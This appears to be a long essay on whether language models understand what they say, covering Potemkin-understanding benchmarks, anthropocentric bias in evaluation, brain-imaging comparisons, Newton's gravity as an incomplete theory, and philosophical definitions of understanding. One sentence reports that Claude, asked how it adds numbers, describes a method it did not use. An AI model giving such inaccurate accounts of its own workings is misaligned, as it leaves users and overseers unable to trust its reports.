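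The paper attributes potemkins partly to incoherence within models. This explanation fits GPT-4o well but fits DeepSeek-R1 badly, which almost never contradicted itself yet still failed half of its edits.

A second procedure started from MMLU, a standard benchmark. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write and answer five related questions, then mark its own answers in a separate conversation. It also had to mark versions of those answers into which it had deliberately put a subtle error. About 31% of the marks were wrong, meaning they didn't match whether the answer was intended to be correct.

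In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly answered that two people with the same great-grandparents but different grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question about two people, where one person's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers, and answered that the two are third cousins. This answer was right, because a parent's grandfather is one's own great-grandfather. The brothers' parents are therefore great-great-grandparents of both people, and third cousins share great-great-grandparents. But when the model marked its own answer, it judged the answer to be wrong.

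The model therefore failed to recognise a correct application of a rule that it had just used correctly. This is inconsistent, but many people who can define "second cousin" would also struggle to work out which of their relatives are second cousins.

Mancoridis and colleagues call the 31% (0.62 on their doubled scale) a lower bound, because a model might also approve its own wrong answers. But the figure also includes errors that have little to do with understanding. If a model makes an arithmetic slip and then catches it while marking its answer, the procedure counts this as a potemkin, as it would for a careful student who caught a slip while checking her work.

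### What rate of mismatch would be abnormal?

The team did not give the tasks to people, but they argue from selected examples that people who understood the concepts would not make these mistakes. The LessWrong post asks for a human baseline but guesses that people would do better than the models. That guess is probably right for many of the literary examples.

The comparison with human experts is less clear for the psychological biases. The material was 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a majority of three psychologists decided whether each post showed a given bias. If each psychologist judges a post correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right about 90% of the time. A fourth, equally accurate psychologist would then disagree with the majority on 26% of the posts, which is a potemkin rate of 0.52 on the paper's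 doubled scale. The models' actual rates on these posts ranged from 0.62 to 0.82. The models may well have been worse than experts, but by much less than a comparison with zero suggests.

Some of the generation tasks also required more than understanding the concept. One asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs with a set number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (nobody can do better without someone else doing worse), and sometimes with no number repeated. An economics student who wrote down such a table without checking it would often get it wrong. The overall average of 40% also combines very different results. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game-theory generation task that counted towards its rate, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed none of its counted generation tasks on psychological biases.

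A correct definition is also an easy keystone. The team partly addressed this by requiring a model to classify some examples correctly as well to pass. Performance on ten further examples was only modestly better under this stricter test, so relying on one question does not fully explain the gap.

People show mismatches of the same kind. Two-year-olds often recite "one, two, three, four, five" but hand over a fistful of toys when someone asks for three. Adults do something similar on the psychologist Peter Wason's selection task. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants choose which cards they need to turn over to check the rule "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other". The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most adults can explain what "if" means,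 but typically only about one in ten chooses exactly those two cards. Many more succeed when the rule is about who may drink alcohol.

Under a literal reading of the paper's definition, most adults have a potemkin understanding of "if". So the rate of mismatch that counts as abnormal depends on the concept. A fair test would give the same items, under the same conditions, to people who had defined the concept correctly, and compare the number and kind of mistakes. A model that failed as often as people would still be unusual if it failed on items that almost everyone gets right.

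### Explaining without doing, and doing without explaining

The opposite mismatch is also common in people. Most cyclists don't know that they begin a left turn by steering briefly to the right, but they can still ride. Psychologists have found that people overestimate how well they understand everyday objects such as zips and toilets, and become less confident once they have to explain how these work.

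Chacón Sartori (2026) reports both mismatches in language models in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*. He had models try to improve the performance of computer programs in two domains, compiler optimisation and the tuning of machine-learning settings, and explain their choices. An explanation counted as correct if the cause it gave matched the measured changes. In the domain where models could observe little of what determined the outcome, the rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of correct explanations. In the domain where they could observe more, the rate of correct explanations was 30 points higher.

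The two domains differ in many ways, so the experiment can't show that the amount models could observe caused the reversal, and Chacón Sartori doesn't claim that it does. Even so, examiners should test a model's explanations and actions separately, because a model that does well at one may not do well at the other. Claude, for example, can add two numbers, but when asked how, it describes a method it didn't use.

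No one seems to have published Potemkin benchmark results for the much stronger models of 2026. The closest recent test is *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026). It measures how well models answer direct questions about what a story character knows or wants, and how well they use that information, for example to predict what the character will do. The gap between the two was pronounced on one benchmark, but on another it ranged from 8.5 percentage points to slightly below zero. On a third, a Qwen model did 7.3 points better at applying the information than at answering directly. Prompts that encouraged step-by-step reasoning or supplied worked examples recovered part of the lost performance without retraining. Where that happened, the models must already have had some of the ability that the first test failed to show.

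Reasoning doesn't always help models spot errors. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) tested whether models could detect subtly falsified definitions. In 78 cases, both reasoning models accepted a false definition that at least one ordinary model rejected. One correct definition described spare parts that stay switched off until a primary part fails, and the false version left out which part had to fail. The paper suggests that the reasoning models filled the gap from background knowledge. Most engineers would probably do the same, so it seems harsh to call this a failure of understanding. The 78 cases also don't show that reasoning makes models worse overall, since that depends on how often it helped.

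### Anthropocentric bias

A human standard can make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) distinguish performance, which is how well a system does on a task, from competence, which is its capacity to do the task under ideal conditions. A student who cheats performs well without competence, while an anxious student may be competent but perform badly. Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers often suspect models of performing well without competence but rarely consider that a model might be competent despite performing badly.

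One form of the bias, which they call auxiliary oversight, is to assume that every failure shows a lack of competence, when some failures occur because the test requires an extra skill. For example, researchers can ask a model whether "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to the two. The second method often gives better results, because the first also requires the model to make explicit judgements about grammar.

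Researchers sometimes unintentionally give people and models different tests. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better.

A model may also fail because it has too little computation for the problem, as a student might get a sum wrong in her head that she could do on paper. One experimental model can revise its internal state any number of times before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few revisions it ranked "jars" first, but after more it ranked the right answer, "glow sticks", first.

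A dispute about letter puzzles shows how hard it is to apply the argument. In these puzzles, if "abcd" becomes "abce", then "ijkl" should become "ijkm". The early 2024 Science News column *Why large language models aren’t headed toward humanlike understanding* describes a version by Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell with altered alphabets. One alphabet swaps "b" and "u", so "qrst" should become "qrsb". People still did well, but the GPT models of the time did much worse. Other researchers replied that the models had failed at counting positions in the alphabet, not at analogy, and Millière and Rathkopf find this plausible.

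The reply is convincing for puzzles that require jumps of several letters, but less so for "qrst", where the solver only has to read which letter comes after "t". Defenders of a model could also blame every failure on some extra demand, which would make the claim of competence impossible to refute. The best safeguard is to remove the supposed obstacle and test the model again, as Lampinen did. Anyone who has to rely on a model under ordinary conditions also has good reason to care how it performs under them, whatever it could do under ideal ones.

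The other form of the bias is mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a system can't be competent unless it uses the method people use. If a model learns a general method for addition, they argue, it can add, even if people do it differently. A lookup table of memorised sums doesn't count, because it fails on new sums, not because people don't use one. They accept that research has to begin with human abilities to know what to look for, but a definition that included how brains physically produce an ability would rule out computers before anyone had tested one.

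Keller and Eisenmann add that a gap between people and models proves that models lack an ability only if abilities are all-or-nothing. People differ from one another too, and nobody says that only the best mathematicians understand arithmetic. This argument holds for small gaps, but it doesn't hold for a model that fails simple cases while passing hard ones, because human ability rarely varies in that way.

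### How children and models learn

Children learn from far less language than models do. By a common estimate, a child has heard up to about 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1, the model underlying Centaur, on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly 100,000 times as much. The comparison is not entirely fair, because children also learn from what they see, touch and do, and evolution has shaped their brains for learning, whereas a model starts pre-training with random parameters.

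Children and language models also learn in a different order. According to Science News, babies learn concepts first and then the words for them, while language models start with words and derive any concepts from them. A toddler has usually met several dogs before she says "dog", so her first mistakes tend to be about which animals the word covers. A model may have processed thousands of definitions of a word before it has to use it. But children sometimes learn the words first too. Some can recite numbers before they can hand over three toys when asked, and they later come to understand numbers.

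Mitchell told a conference in 2024 that the core of understanding is "being reliable and doing the right thing in a new situation". By that standard, how a system learned doesn't settle whether it understands, since a slow learner can end up knowing as much as a fast one. But how it learned does affect how to interpret the evidence, because a ten-year-old who gives a good definition has probably seen few definitions to copy.

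### Sentence meaning in brains and models

Fodor and colleagues asked in *When word order matters* (*eLife*, October 2025, revised May 2026) whether language models represent sentence meaning as human brains do. Thirty people read 108 short sentences in a powerful brain scanner. The sentences came in six groups with largely the same vocabulary, and within each group some sentences swapped the roles of the people or things involved, much as "the dog bit the postman" and "the postman bit the dog" do.

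The researchers could not compare a pattern of brain activity directly with a model's vector, so they compared similarities. For each pair of sentences $i$ and $j$, they measured how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar the model's two vectors were. They then calculated the correlation across pairs:

$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}\big(s_{\text{brain}}(i,j),\; s_{\text{model}}(i,j)\big).$$

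A high value means that the sentences the model treats as similar also produce similar brain activity. The team did this for several language models and for three simpler representations. One averaged the vectors of a sentence's words and ignored their order. Another was a graph of the relations between the words. A hybrid sorted the words by role, such as who acted and who was acted on, before comparing their vectors. A separate group of 502 people rated how similar the sentences were in meaning. These are the correlations for the 918 pairs of sentences from the same group:

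| Representation | With brain activity | With people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 |
| Language models | −0.045 | 0.639 |
| Graph of relations | 0.047 | 0.533 |
| Hybrid | 0.070 | 0.698 |

The language models did better than the average that ignored word order but worse than the hybrid. They tended to treat sentences with swapped roles as more alike than people did. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) had also found a contrast with human judgements in their study of how four language models represent who did what to whom.

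Fodor and colleagues found that the overall geometry of language models' sentence vectors differed from the brain's, mostly in models built to produce such vectors and not in the chatbots people use. The news site Infobae reported that models "fail" on sentences with swapped roles, but the study does not show this. Fodor and colleagues stress that models can represent roles, and report that when they asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the sentences, its ratings matched people's very closely. They also used GPT-4 to label the roles for their hybrid.

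Brain activity is also an awkward standard of understanding. Even the hybrid's correlation with it was tiny, partly because scans are noisy. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that people's ratings matched the brain data less well than some of the models did. The researchers think this may be because the raters compared sentences side by side, while the people in the scanner read them one at a time. But if a poor match showed a lack of understanding, we would have to conclude that the raters didn't understand the sentences either.

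Other research has emphasised the similarities. *Study Finds Human Language Processing Mirrors How AI Understands Words* (Edwards, 2026) describes an experiment in which people listened to a 30-minute story, and their brains seemed to build up meaning step by step in a way that resembled language models. The two results are compatible because a model can predict much of the brain activity during a natural story from which words occur, whereas Fodor and colleagues chose sentences for which the words alone are not enough to predict it.

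Their result counts against Hinton's claim that models understand language in much the same way as people, at least for the models and sentences they tested. It is much weaker evidence on whether models understand at all, because internal structures can match a domain without matching a brain. For example, a model that stores the two sentences about the dog and the postman unusually close together can still work out whether the dog or the postman needs a bandage.

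## The comparison with Newton's incomplete theory of gravity

People often object that a language model can't understand a subject because its picture of the subject has gaps and mistakes. Isaac Newton's picture of gravity also had gaps and mistakes, but few people would say that he didn't understand gravity. This suggests an argument:

1. Newton understood gravity.
2. His theory of gravity was incomplete and, strictly speaking, false.
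3. So someone can understand a subject through a theory that is incomplete and false.
4. So gaps and errors do not by themselves show that a language model fails to understand a subject.

If the argument works, showing that a network's model of a domain is incomplete isn't enough to show that the network doesn't understand the domain. A critic who finds that an Othello network tracks only part of the board, for example, still has to explain why that gap matters more than the gap in Newton's theory did.

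The argument gives no positive reason to think any language model understands anything. Good doctors sometimes misdiagnose patients, so one wrong diagnosis doesn't settle whether someone is a good doctor. The argument also doesn't answer objections that aren't about gaps, such as the claim that understanding requires consciousness.

### What Newton explained and what he left open

According to the theory that Newton published in 1687, every body attracts every other with a force that weakens with the square of the distance between them. He tested this by comparing the Moon with a falling stone. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as a stone at the surface, so its acceleration towards the Earth should be $60^2 = 3{,}600$ times smaller:

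$$\frac{9.8}{3600} \approx 0.00272 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

The Moon's actual acceleration follows from the radius of its orbit ($r$ = 384,400 km) and the time it takes to go round ($T$ = 27.3 days):

$$\frac{4\pi^2 r}{T^2} \approx 0.00272 \text{ m/s}^2.$$

The two numbers agree, which is strong evidence that the same force pulls on the Moon and the stone. Newton used the same law to derive Kepler's laws, explain the tides and estimate the masses of Jupiter and Saturn from the motion of their moons. In 1846 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used it to calculate the position of an unseen planet from disturbances in Uranus's orbit, and astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within a degree of that position.

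Newton's law of gravity describes how strong the pull is but gives no mechanism for it, and Newton was open about this. In a letter of 1693, he called it absurd to suppose that one body could act on another across empty space with nothing to carry the force. In an essay he added to his book in 1713, he wrote that he had not been able to discover the cause of gravity's properties, and he declined to guess, writing "I feign no hypotheses".

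Newton also couldn't explain why heavy and light bodies fall equally fast. In his theory, mass determines both how strongly gravity pulls on a body and how strongly the body resists acceleration, so the two effects cancel. He confirmed this with pendulums but had no reason to expect it. Strevens (2013), in *No Understanding without Explanation*, notes that the explanation came only with Einstein's general theory of relativity.

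### An error of 43 arcseconds a century

Mercury's elliptical orbit around the Sun slowly turns, by about 575 arcseconds a century (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Under Newton's law, the pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of these: about 278 from Venus, 154 from Jupiter, 90 from the Earth and 10 from the rest. Le Verrier reported in 1859 that the planets could not account for all of the turning, and later measurements put the shortfall at 43 arcseconds.

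In general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915, the ellipse turns even if there are no other planets. The extra angle per orbit, in radians, is

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi GM}{c^2 a (1 - e^2)},$$

where $M$ is the Sun's mass, $c$ is the speed of light, $a$ is half the length of the ellipse and $e$ measures how elongated it is. For the Sun, $GM/c^2$ is 1.477 km. Mercury has $a$ = 57.9 million km and $e$ = 0.206, so

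$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{6\pi \times 1.477}{57.9 \times 10^6 \times 0.958} \approx 5.02 \times 10^{-7} \text{ radians} \approx 0.1035 \text{ arcseconds}.$$

Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, and $415 \times 0.1035 \approx 43$.

Mercury travels through about 538 million arcseconds in a century, so Newton's law was wrong by about one part in 12.5 million. The error would take more than 4,000 years to add up to the width of the full Moon as seen from Earth.

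It was also an orderly error. The same formula gives the correction for every planet, and the correction gets smaller with distance from the Sun:

| Planet | Relativistic correction per century |
|---|---|
| Mercury | 43.0 arcseconds |
| Venus | 8.6 arcseconds |
| Earth | 3.8 arcseconds |
| Mars | 1.4 arcseconds |

The accuracy of Newton's law depends on the size of $GM/(c^2 r)$, which is about 0.00000003 at Mercury's distance from the Sun. The law fails badly where this number is no longer small, as near a black hole, or where objects move at a large fraction of the speed of light. Someone who knows these conditions knows how far to trust the law.

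Before Einstein, people tried to repair the theory in other ways. Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, which astronomers looked for and never found. In 1894 the astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. This gives the right answer for Mercury, but it turns every other orbit by the same angle per revolution. The Moon goes round the Earth about 1,337 times a century, so its orbit would turn by an extra 138 arcseconds in that time. More precise work on the Moon's motion ruled this out.

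### Whether a false theory can give understanding

Philosophers call a mental state factive if its content must be true. Knowledge is factive, because nobody can know something false. If understanding is also factive, the premise that Newton understood gravity is doubtful.

The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues that understanding is not factive, using theories of planetary motion as an example. Copernicus held that the Earth goes round the Sun in a circle. Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse, and astronomers today speak only of how the Earth and the Sun move relative to each other. Copernicus's central claim was false, but his theory was still a major advance in understanding, and Kepler's was another. Nobody claims that science has reached the final truth about how planets move. If understanding required that truth, Elgin argues, we could not call any of this history a growth in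 understanding.

Elgin (2007), in *Understanding and The Facts*, also points to idealisations, false descriptions that scientists use on purpose. The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they exerted no forces on one another at a distance. No such gas exists, but the law helps scientists understand real ones. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski makes a similar point about the claim that objects in a vacuum accelerate towards the Earth at 32 feet per second every second. The claim ignores the pull of everything except the Earth, but she thinks that for most purposes it gives us more understanding than the far more complicated truth would. Rancourt (2014), in *Better understanding through falsehood*, argues that a person can understand more by adopting beliefs that are less accurate overall.

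One worry is that this counts too much as understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* points out that a drug-induced delusion can be perfectly coherent, and that students say things like "I thought I understood this subject" after a bad grade. Carter and Gordon object that views like Zagzebski's don't easily explain why people consider the facts at all when they judge whether someone understands. These objections are weaker against Elgin's view, because in *Models in Scientific Understanding* she requires a person's account of a subject to be "grounded in fact", respond to evidence and support useful inferences. A delusion fails the first two requirements. But she leaves it vague how much falsehood an account can contain and still be grounded in fact.

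Duncan Pritchard, another philosopher, has a good reply about idealisations such as the ideal gas law. Scientists accept the law as a useful fiction without believing it, so they need not have any false beliefs about gases. Someone who believed the law was literally true would understand gases less well. The reply doesn't apply to Newton, because he believed his law.

### Three stricter views

Jonathan Kvanvig holds that a person can understand a subject despite false beliefs about minor matters, but only if all her central beliefs about it are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) quotes him on "the factive character of both knowledge and understanding", while the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes his view as moderate because it allows minor errors. But nobody has said what makes a belief central. The view also has the odd implication that one false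 central belief would destroy someone's understanding of a huge subject, even if everything else she believes about it is true.

Strevens holds that to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it. Young-earth creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon in about a year. Even if their story is coherent, they don't understand how the canyon formed, because the story is wrong. Strevens still allows explanations to contain idealisations. On his interpretation, a physicist who sets the forces between distant molecules to zero is saying that those forces make no difference to the behaviour she wants to explain. Similarly, someone who states a law without qualification may mean only that it holds under certain conditions, and her intentions can determine what those conditions are.

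That works well for an engineer who uses Newton's law today to send a rocket to the Moon, because she means it to apply to slow bodies in weak gravity, where it is very nearly true. That works less well for Newton, who meant his law to be universal.

Kareem Khalifa asks for less. According to *Towards Ideal Understanding* (Hubert and Malfatti, 2023), he holds that someone has minimal understanding of why something happens if she believes one approximately true explanation of it. This is close to the middle view that a person's central claims must be roughly true, and it leaves open what "roughly" means. Newton's predictions were nearly perfect, but in general relativity no force pulls on the planets. They follow the straightest possible paths through a spacetime curved by the Sun's mass. Khalifa also requires an explanation to meet any reasonable demands about what exists, so Newton's might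 fail if we insist that his force be real. But Newton was right that the orbits depend on the Sun's mass and on distance, and almost exactly right about how.

To see what these views imply for a language model, suppose that one correctly explains why spring tides come at new and full moon, but says that the Earth's spin throws up the bulge of water on the side away from the Moon. This is a common mistake. The Moon's pull causes both bulges. Kepler is a useful comparison, because he got the shape of the orbits right and the cause wrong. He thought that a force from the rotating Sun swept the planets around. The four views then give roughly these verdicts:

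| View | Kepler | Newton | The model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elgin: false central claims are allowed if the account is grounded in fact | Understood the planets better than Copernicus | Understood them better than Kepler | Has some understanding of tides, if it responds to evidence |
| Kvanvig: central claims must be true | Did not understand the planets, if the cause is central | Did not understand gravity, if a universal force is central | Does not understand tides, if the far bulge is central |
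| Strevens: each thing needs a correct explanation | Did not understand why orbits are ellipses | Did, if his law counts as correct for slow bodies in weak gravity | Understands spring tides but not why there are two tides a day |
| Khalifa: an approximately true explanation is enough | Doubtful, though he rightly looked for the cause in the Sun | Did, unless the force has to be real | Understands spring tides, but probably not the second tide |

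For a patchy model, Strevens and Khalifa give the most useful answers because they consider one explanation at a time. On their views, the model can be wrong about the far bulge and still understand spring tides. Queloz and Beckmann similarly ask whether a model understands what it is doing in a given case.

Only Kvanvig's view, strictly applied, clearly rejects the premise that Newton understood gravity. But physicists still can't reconcile general relativity with quantum mechanics, so at least one of today's central theories is probably false somewhere too. If false central claims rule out understanding, then perhaps nobody understands gravity, and saying that a language model doesn't is no special criticism of the model.

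A defender of factivity can also accept that Newton's theory provides understanding. Hubert and Malfatti argue that people with the right background knowledge can extract true beliefs from a false theory. They apply this even to the theory of phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought materials released when they burned. Modern chemists know that a burning metal gives up electrons to oxygen, so the old theory was right that the metal loses something. Newton's theory contains far more such truths, for example that the same law governs stones and moons. *The truth about better understanding* also defends a strictly factive theory against Elgin's argument from scientific progress.

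### Degrees of understanding, and understanding a theory

All of these philosophers can accept that understanding comes in degrees. Hubert and Malfatti add that there can still be a threshold below which it is false to say that someone understands. The threshold depends on the context. We may say that a ten-year-old understands the tides but that a harbour pilot who knows just as much does not. So two people can agree about how well a language model explains tides but disagree about whether it understands them, because one holds it to the standard for a ten-year-old and the other to the standard for a pilot.

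Strevens also distinguishes understanding why something happens from understanding a theory. Someone understands a theory if they can use it to explain things, or at least follow such explanations, whether or not the theory is true. Historians of science understand phlogiston theory well, though the chemists who believed it did not understand combustion. A natural measure of this kind of understanding is the share of the theory's possible explanations that a person can give. A model that could give such explanations for most textbook problems would understand Newton's theory to a high degree, even though the theory is false.

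Someone can recite a theory without understanding what it explains. Strevens imagines a person who knows Newton's laws and has learned from a reliable source that Kepler's laws follow from them, but can't see how. That person doesn't understand Kepler's laws, and neither does a language model that can only repeat the derivation from its training data.

### How people use Newton in arguments about AI

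An essay on language models on the blog Strange Loop Canon drew several comments about Newton. One reader treated understanding as a scale, on which Ptolemy's epicycles, the circles upon circles that ancient astronomers used to predict the planets, "represent understanding" and Newton represents understanding of a higher quality. On this view, language models would already have some understanding. This goes further than the Newton argument, which doesn't cover epicycles. Elgin might accept it, but enough circles can reproduce almost any path, including paths that no planet could follow, so a good fit from epicycles is weak evidence that the astronomer has found anything true about how planets move.

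Others use Newton as the standard that language models fail to reach. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study* discusses the orbit experiment, in which a network predicted planets' orbits well but produced five inconsistent laws of force. The article compares the network to Kepler, who could say what the planets do but not why. It answers the objection that Newton was also wrong by saying that his framework was incomplete but still explanatory. In *Do LLMs truly understand the world*, Mohit similarly writes that language models compress patterns in text, whereas Newton found a few variables that predict any trajectory.

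This is a fair use of the example, because it criticises the network for lacking a general law, which Newton had, and not for being incomplete. But The Algorithmic Bridge goes too far when it concludes that such models are "inherently ill-equipped" to recover world models. Liu and colleagues later trained a network of the same general type that represented the force almost perfectly.

The article also quotes Noam Chomsky, who made the point in 2011. He said that someone could film the leaves blowing about outside his office window and analyse the videos until they predicted what would happen next better than any physicist could. Physicists instead study balls rolling down frictionless planes, which don't exist. Chomsky prefers the physicists' approach, and most scientists would agree. Anyone who does accepts that a false, simplified picture can be worth more than accurate prediction, so it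 would be inconsistent for them to dismiss a language model merely because its picture of the world is simplified and partly false.

It is harder to find people in AI debates who say that Newton didn't understand gravity either. The nearest example is another comment on Strange Loop Canon, whose author had argued that language models learn patterns but often miss the "generators" behind them. The commenter asked whether generators always exist, since even our model of gravity is incomplete and "we don't entirely understand the full complexity of the system". If physicists only have better patterns, relying on patterns doesn't set language models apart from them.

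Newton's contemporaries Leibniz and Huygens thought that a real explanation of gravity had to describe something pushing on the planets, and that an attraction across empty space explained nothing. In *Knowledge Machine*, Strevens quotes the historian Peter Dear, who says that there are "no timeless, ahistorical criteria" for what satisfies the understanding. Physicists came to accept Newton's law without a mechanism, and by their standard he had explained the orbits.

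Newton didn't understand why masses attract, and in that sense he didn't understand gravity. But if that means he understood nothing about gravity, physicists today understand nothing about it either. Strevens points out that if general relativity is a fundamental theory, no deeper law explains it, and nobody understands why mass affects spacetime as it does. It is more sensible to say that Newton understood why the planets move in ellipses but not why gravity exists. Much of the disagreement over Newton's example disappears once people say which of these they mean.

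### What a language model would have to share with Newton

The comparison with Newton makes language models look good because his theory of gravity, though incomplete, had strengths that other incomplete theories may lack. It applied one law to many kinds of cases, its errors followed a simple rule, and Newton knew some of what it left unexplained. A language model could have any of these strengths, and each would produce different evidence.

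An examiner could test for a single law by changing it. She tells the model to suppose that gravity weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square, and then asks about several different things:

| Question | Inverse square | Inverse cube |
|---|---|---|
| How much weaker is the Earth's pull at the Moon than at the ground? | 3,600 times | 216,000 times |
| How long is the year of a planet on a circular orbit four times as wide as that of a planet with a one-year orbit? | 8 years | 16 years |
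| How strong would the lunar tide be if the Moon were twice as far away? | One-eighth as strong | One-sixteenth as strong |

The familiar answers are common in training data, and the altered ones are much rarer. A model that had learned each fact separately might correct only the first answer. If a model changed all of them correctly, over many such questions, that would show it can apply one law across different cases. Researchers could then look inside it for a shared mechanism, like the 28 neurons that Llama uses both for ordinary sums and for counting months.

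The requirement that errors be orderly is harder to meet. The error in Newton's law depends on a few physical quantities, while a language model's answer can also change with the wording of the question. In the Potemkin study, GPT-4o often contradicted its own labels, but two reasoning models rarely did.

Newton didn't know where his law would fail, and nobody found a clear failure in Mercury's orbit until 1859. So it would be unfair to require a model to know its own limits in full, but someone needs to be able to describe them. Suppose a model gets 50 out of 1,000 questions about tides wrong. If 48 of the mistakes concern harbours with only one high tide a day, a user can check its answers about those harbours and mostly trust the rest, but if the mistakes are scattered at random, she has to check everything. To find out which is the case, an examiner should write down where she expects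 the model to fail and then test it on new questions inside and outside that area.

Knowing what one has left unexplained is the easiest of these strengths to fake. A language model can write that Newton never found the cause of gravity because that statement appears in thousands of books. The model's confidence is slightly better evidence if it matches how often the model is right. For example, about 140 of 200 answers given with 70% confidence should be correct. But such a match shows only that the model can distinguish its stronger answers from its weaker ones, whereas Newton could identify the question his theory didn't answer.

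A better test would use a world that no book describes. Researchers could simulate planets that obey an invented law of force, make the innermost orbit turn slightly more than that law predicts, and give the model the observations without mentioning the anomaly. They would then ask for a law and for anything the law fails to explain. The model might ignore the innermost planet or, as Hall did, adjust an exponent to fit it. An answer with something like Newton's candour would include the law that fits the other planets, the size of the innermost planet's departure from it, and an admission that the cause is unknown.

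## Whether "understanding" can be defined without begging the question

An examiner who tests a language model on invented planets also has to decide what result would count as understanding. If she chooses her definition badly, the test will make no difference. Suppose she holds that to understand a subject is to grasp it as a living mind does. She can then argue:

1. To understand tides is to grasp them as a living mind does.
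2. A language model is not a living mind.
3. Therefore a language model does not understand tides.

The argument is valid, but it begs the question by assuming what it is supposed to prove. Someone who thinks a model might understand tides has no reason to accept the first premise, and nothing the model could do would count against the conclusion.

The opposite mistake is to define understanding a subject as passing the tests we set. Both sides may already agree that the model passes. They disagree about whether passing is enough, and this definition makes it enough without giving an argument. It also lets whoever writes the tests decide the outcome by making them easier or harder.

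A question-begging definition can still be correct. Perhaps only living things can understand anything, but a definition that says so assumes the conclusion instead of arguing for it. Searle, by contrast, gave an argument that understanding depends on the causal powers of brains, which other people could examine. A definition can also exclude something harmlessly if nobody disputes the exclusion, as "A bachelor is an unmarried man" excludes husbands.

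A less obvious way to beg the question is to say that a model can't have some mental capacity because its operations are merely statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats this as a fallacy. A brain could be described just as accurately as merely cells passing signals to other cells. The paper argues that what matters is whether a model's operations, organised in the right way, carry out the same processes as a mind, and that researchers can find this out only by studying trained models. This is a good reply, but it assumes that carrying out the right processes is enough, which Searle denied.

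### Conditions for a fair definition

A definition that leaves the dispute open should meet four conditions:

1. It counts clear human cases as understanding, such as an oceanographer's grasp of tides.
2. It excludes things that both sides agree do not understand, such as a printed tide table.
3. The examiner fixes it before she sees any results.
4. She can name one result that would show that a language model understands and another that would show that it doesn't.

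The first condition rules out standards that people can't meet, such as having a complete and true theory.

The third matters most when one result has two reasonable explanations. Psychologists use stories to test whether children can keep track of other people's beliefs. In one story, a bag labelled "chocolate" contains popcorn, and the child has to say what somebody who has only read the label will expect to find. Keller and Eisenmann describe how the psychologist Tomer Ullman changed such stories in 2023, for example by making the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 could pass the original but often answered as if the person couldn't see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that models probably don't represent what others believe. Pi and colleagues later found that many errors of this kind disappeared when the story spelled out what a transparent bag lets people see.

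The models may have failed the test because they didn't understand transparent bags, rather than because they didn't understand beliefs. Someone who chooses between these explanations after the test can keep whichever view she started with. She should decide beforehand whether knowing about transparent bags is part of the ability she is testing.

A definition that requires consciousness doesn't beg the question, because its wording leaves open whether a machine could be conscious. But it has trouble meeting the fourth condition, because nobody can yet name a result that both sides would accept as showing whether a machine is conscious.

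### Five definitions applied to five cases

The grid below applies five definitions of understanding to a lookup table, a pocket calculator, a student who has crammed, Isaac Newton and a current language model. The domain is addition for the calculator and tides for the others. The lookup table holds a correct answer to every question in the examiner's range and nothing else. The student memorised the standard questions and answers the night before an exam.

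| Definition of understanding | Lookup table | Calculator | Crammed student | Newton | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural: right responses over a wide enough range | Yes | Yes, for sums | No | Yes | Awaits a wide test with new questions |
| Functional: can use what it has learned for new purposes | No | No | No | Yes | Awaits a test on unfamiliar practical problems |
| Mechanistic: answers come from internal structures that match the domain | No | Yes | Presumably not | Presumably | Awaits a search inside the model |
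| Grounded: its words connect with the things they stand for | Disputed | Disputed | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Conscious: has the experience of understanding | Presumably not | Presumably not | Yes, if she feels confident | Yes | No agreed test |

The lookup table satisfies only the behavioural definition, which is why Ned Block used one to argue against that definition. His version stored a reply for every possible conversation, so it could give a crew instructions for refloating their yacht. A defender of the functional definition would have to say that the table has learned nothing, because its programmers worked out all the replies.

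The calculator satisfies the mechanistic definition because its circuits add digit by digit and carry, as the structure of addition requires. Most people would want to exclude the calculator, so the definition would also have to require some generality.

The student has paddled in the sea and feels ready for the exam. If either grounding or the experience of understanding were enough, she would understand tides, even though she can't answer an unfamiliar question about them. People who stress grounding or consciousness usually mean that a system needs it in addition to some ability. Even for people, it is unclear how much direct contact with a subject understanding requires. Newton had certainly seen water and the Moon, but he depended partly on what others had written, including tide measurements from observers at Plymouth and Bristol.

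Only the functional definition matches the verdict that most people would expect in each of the first four columns. This supports it less than it seems to, because a definition that required both functional ability and consciousness would match the same four verdicts. Newton had both, and the other three lack the ability. Choosing between the two definitions would require a system that had the ability but was not conscious. Whether a language model is such a system is part of the dispute, so no list of agreed cases can settle it.

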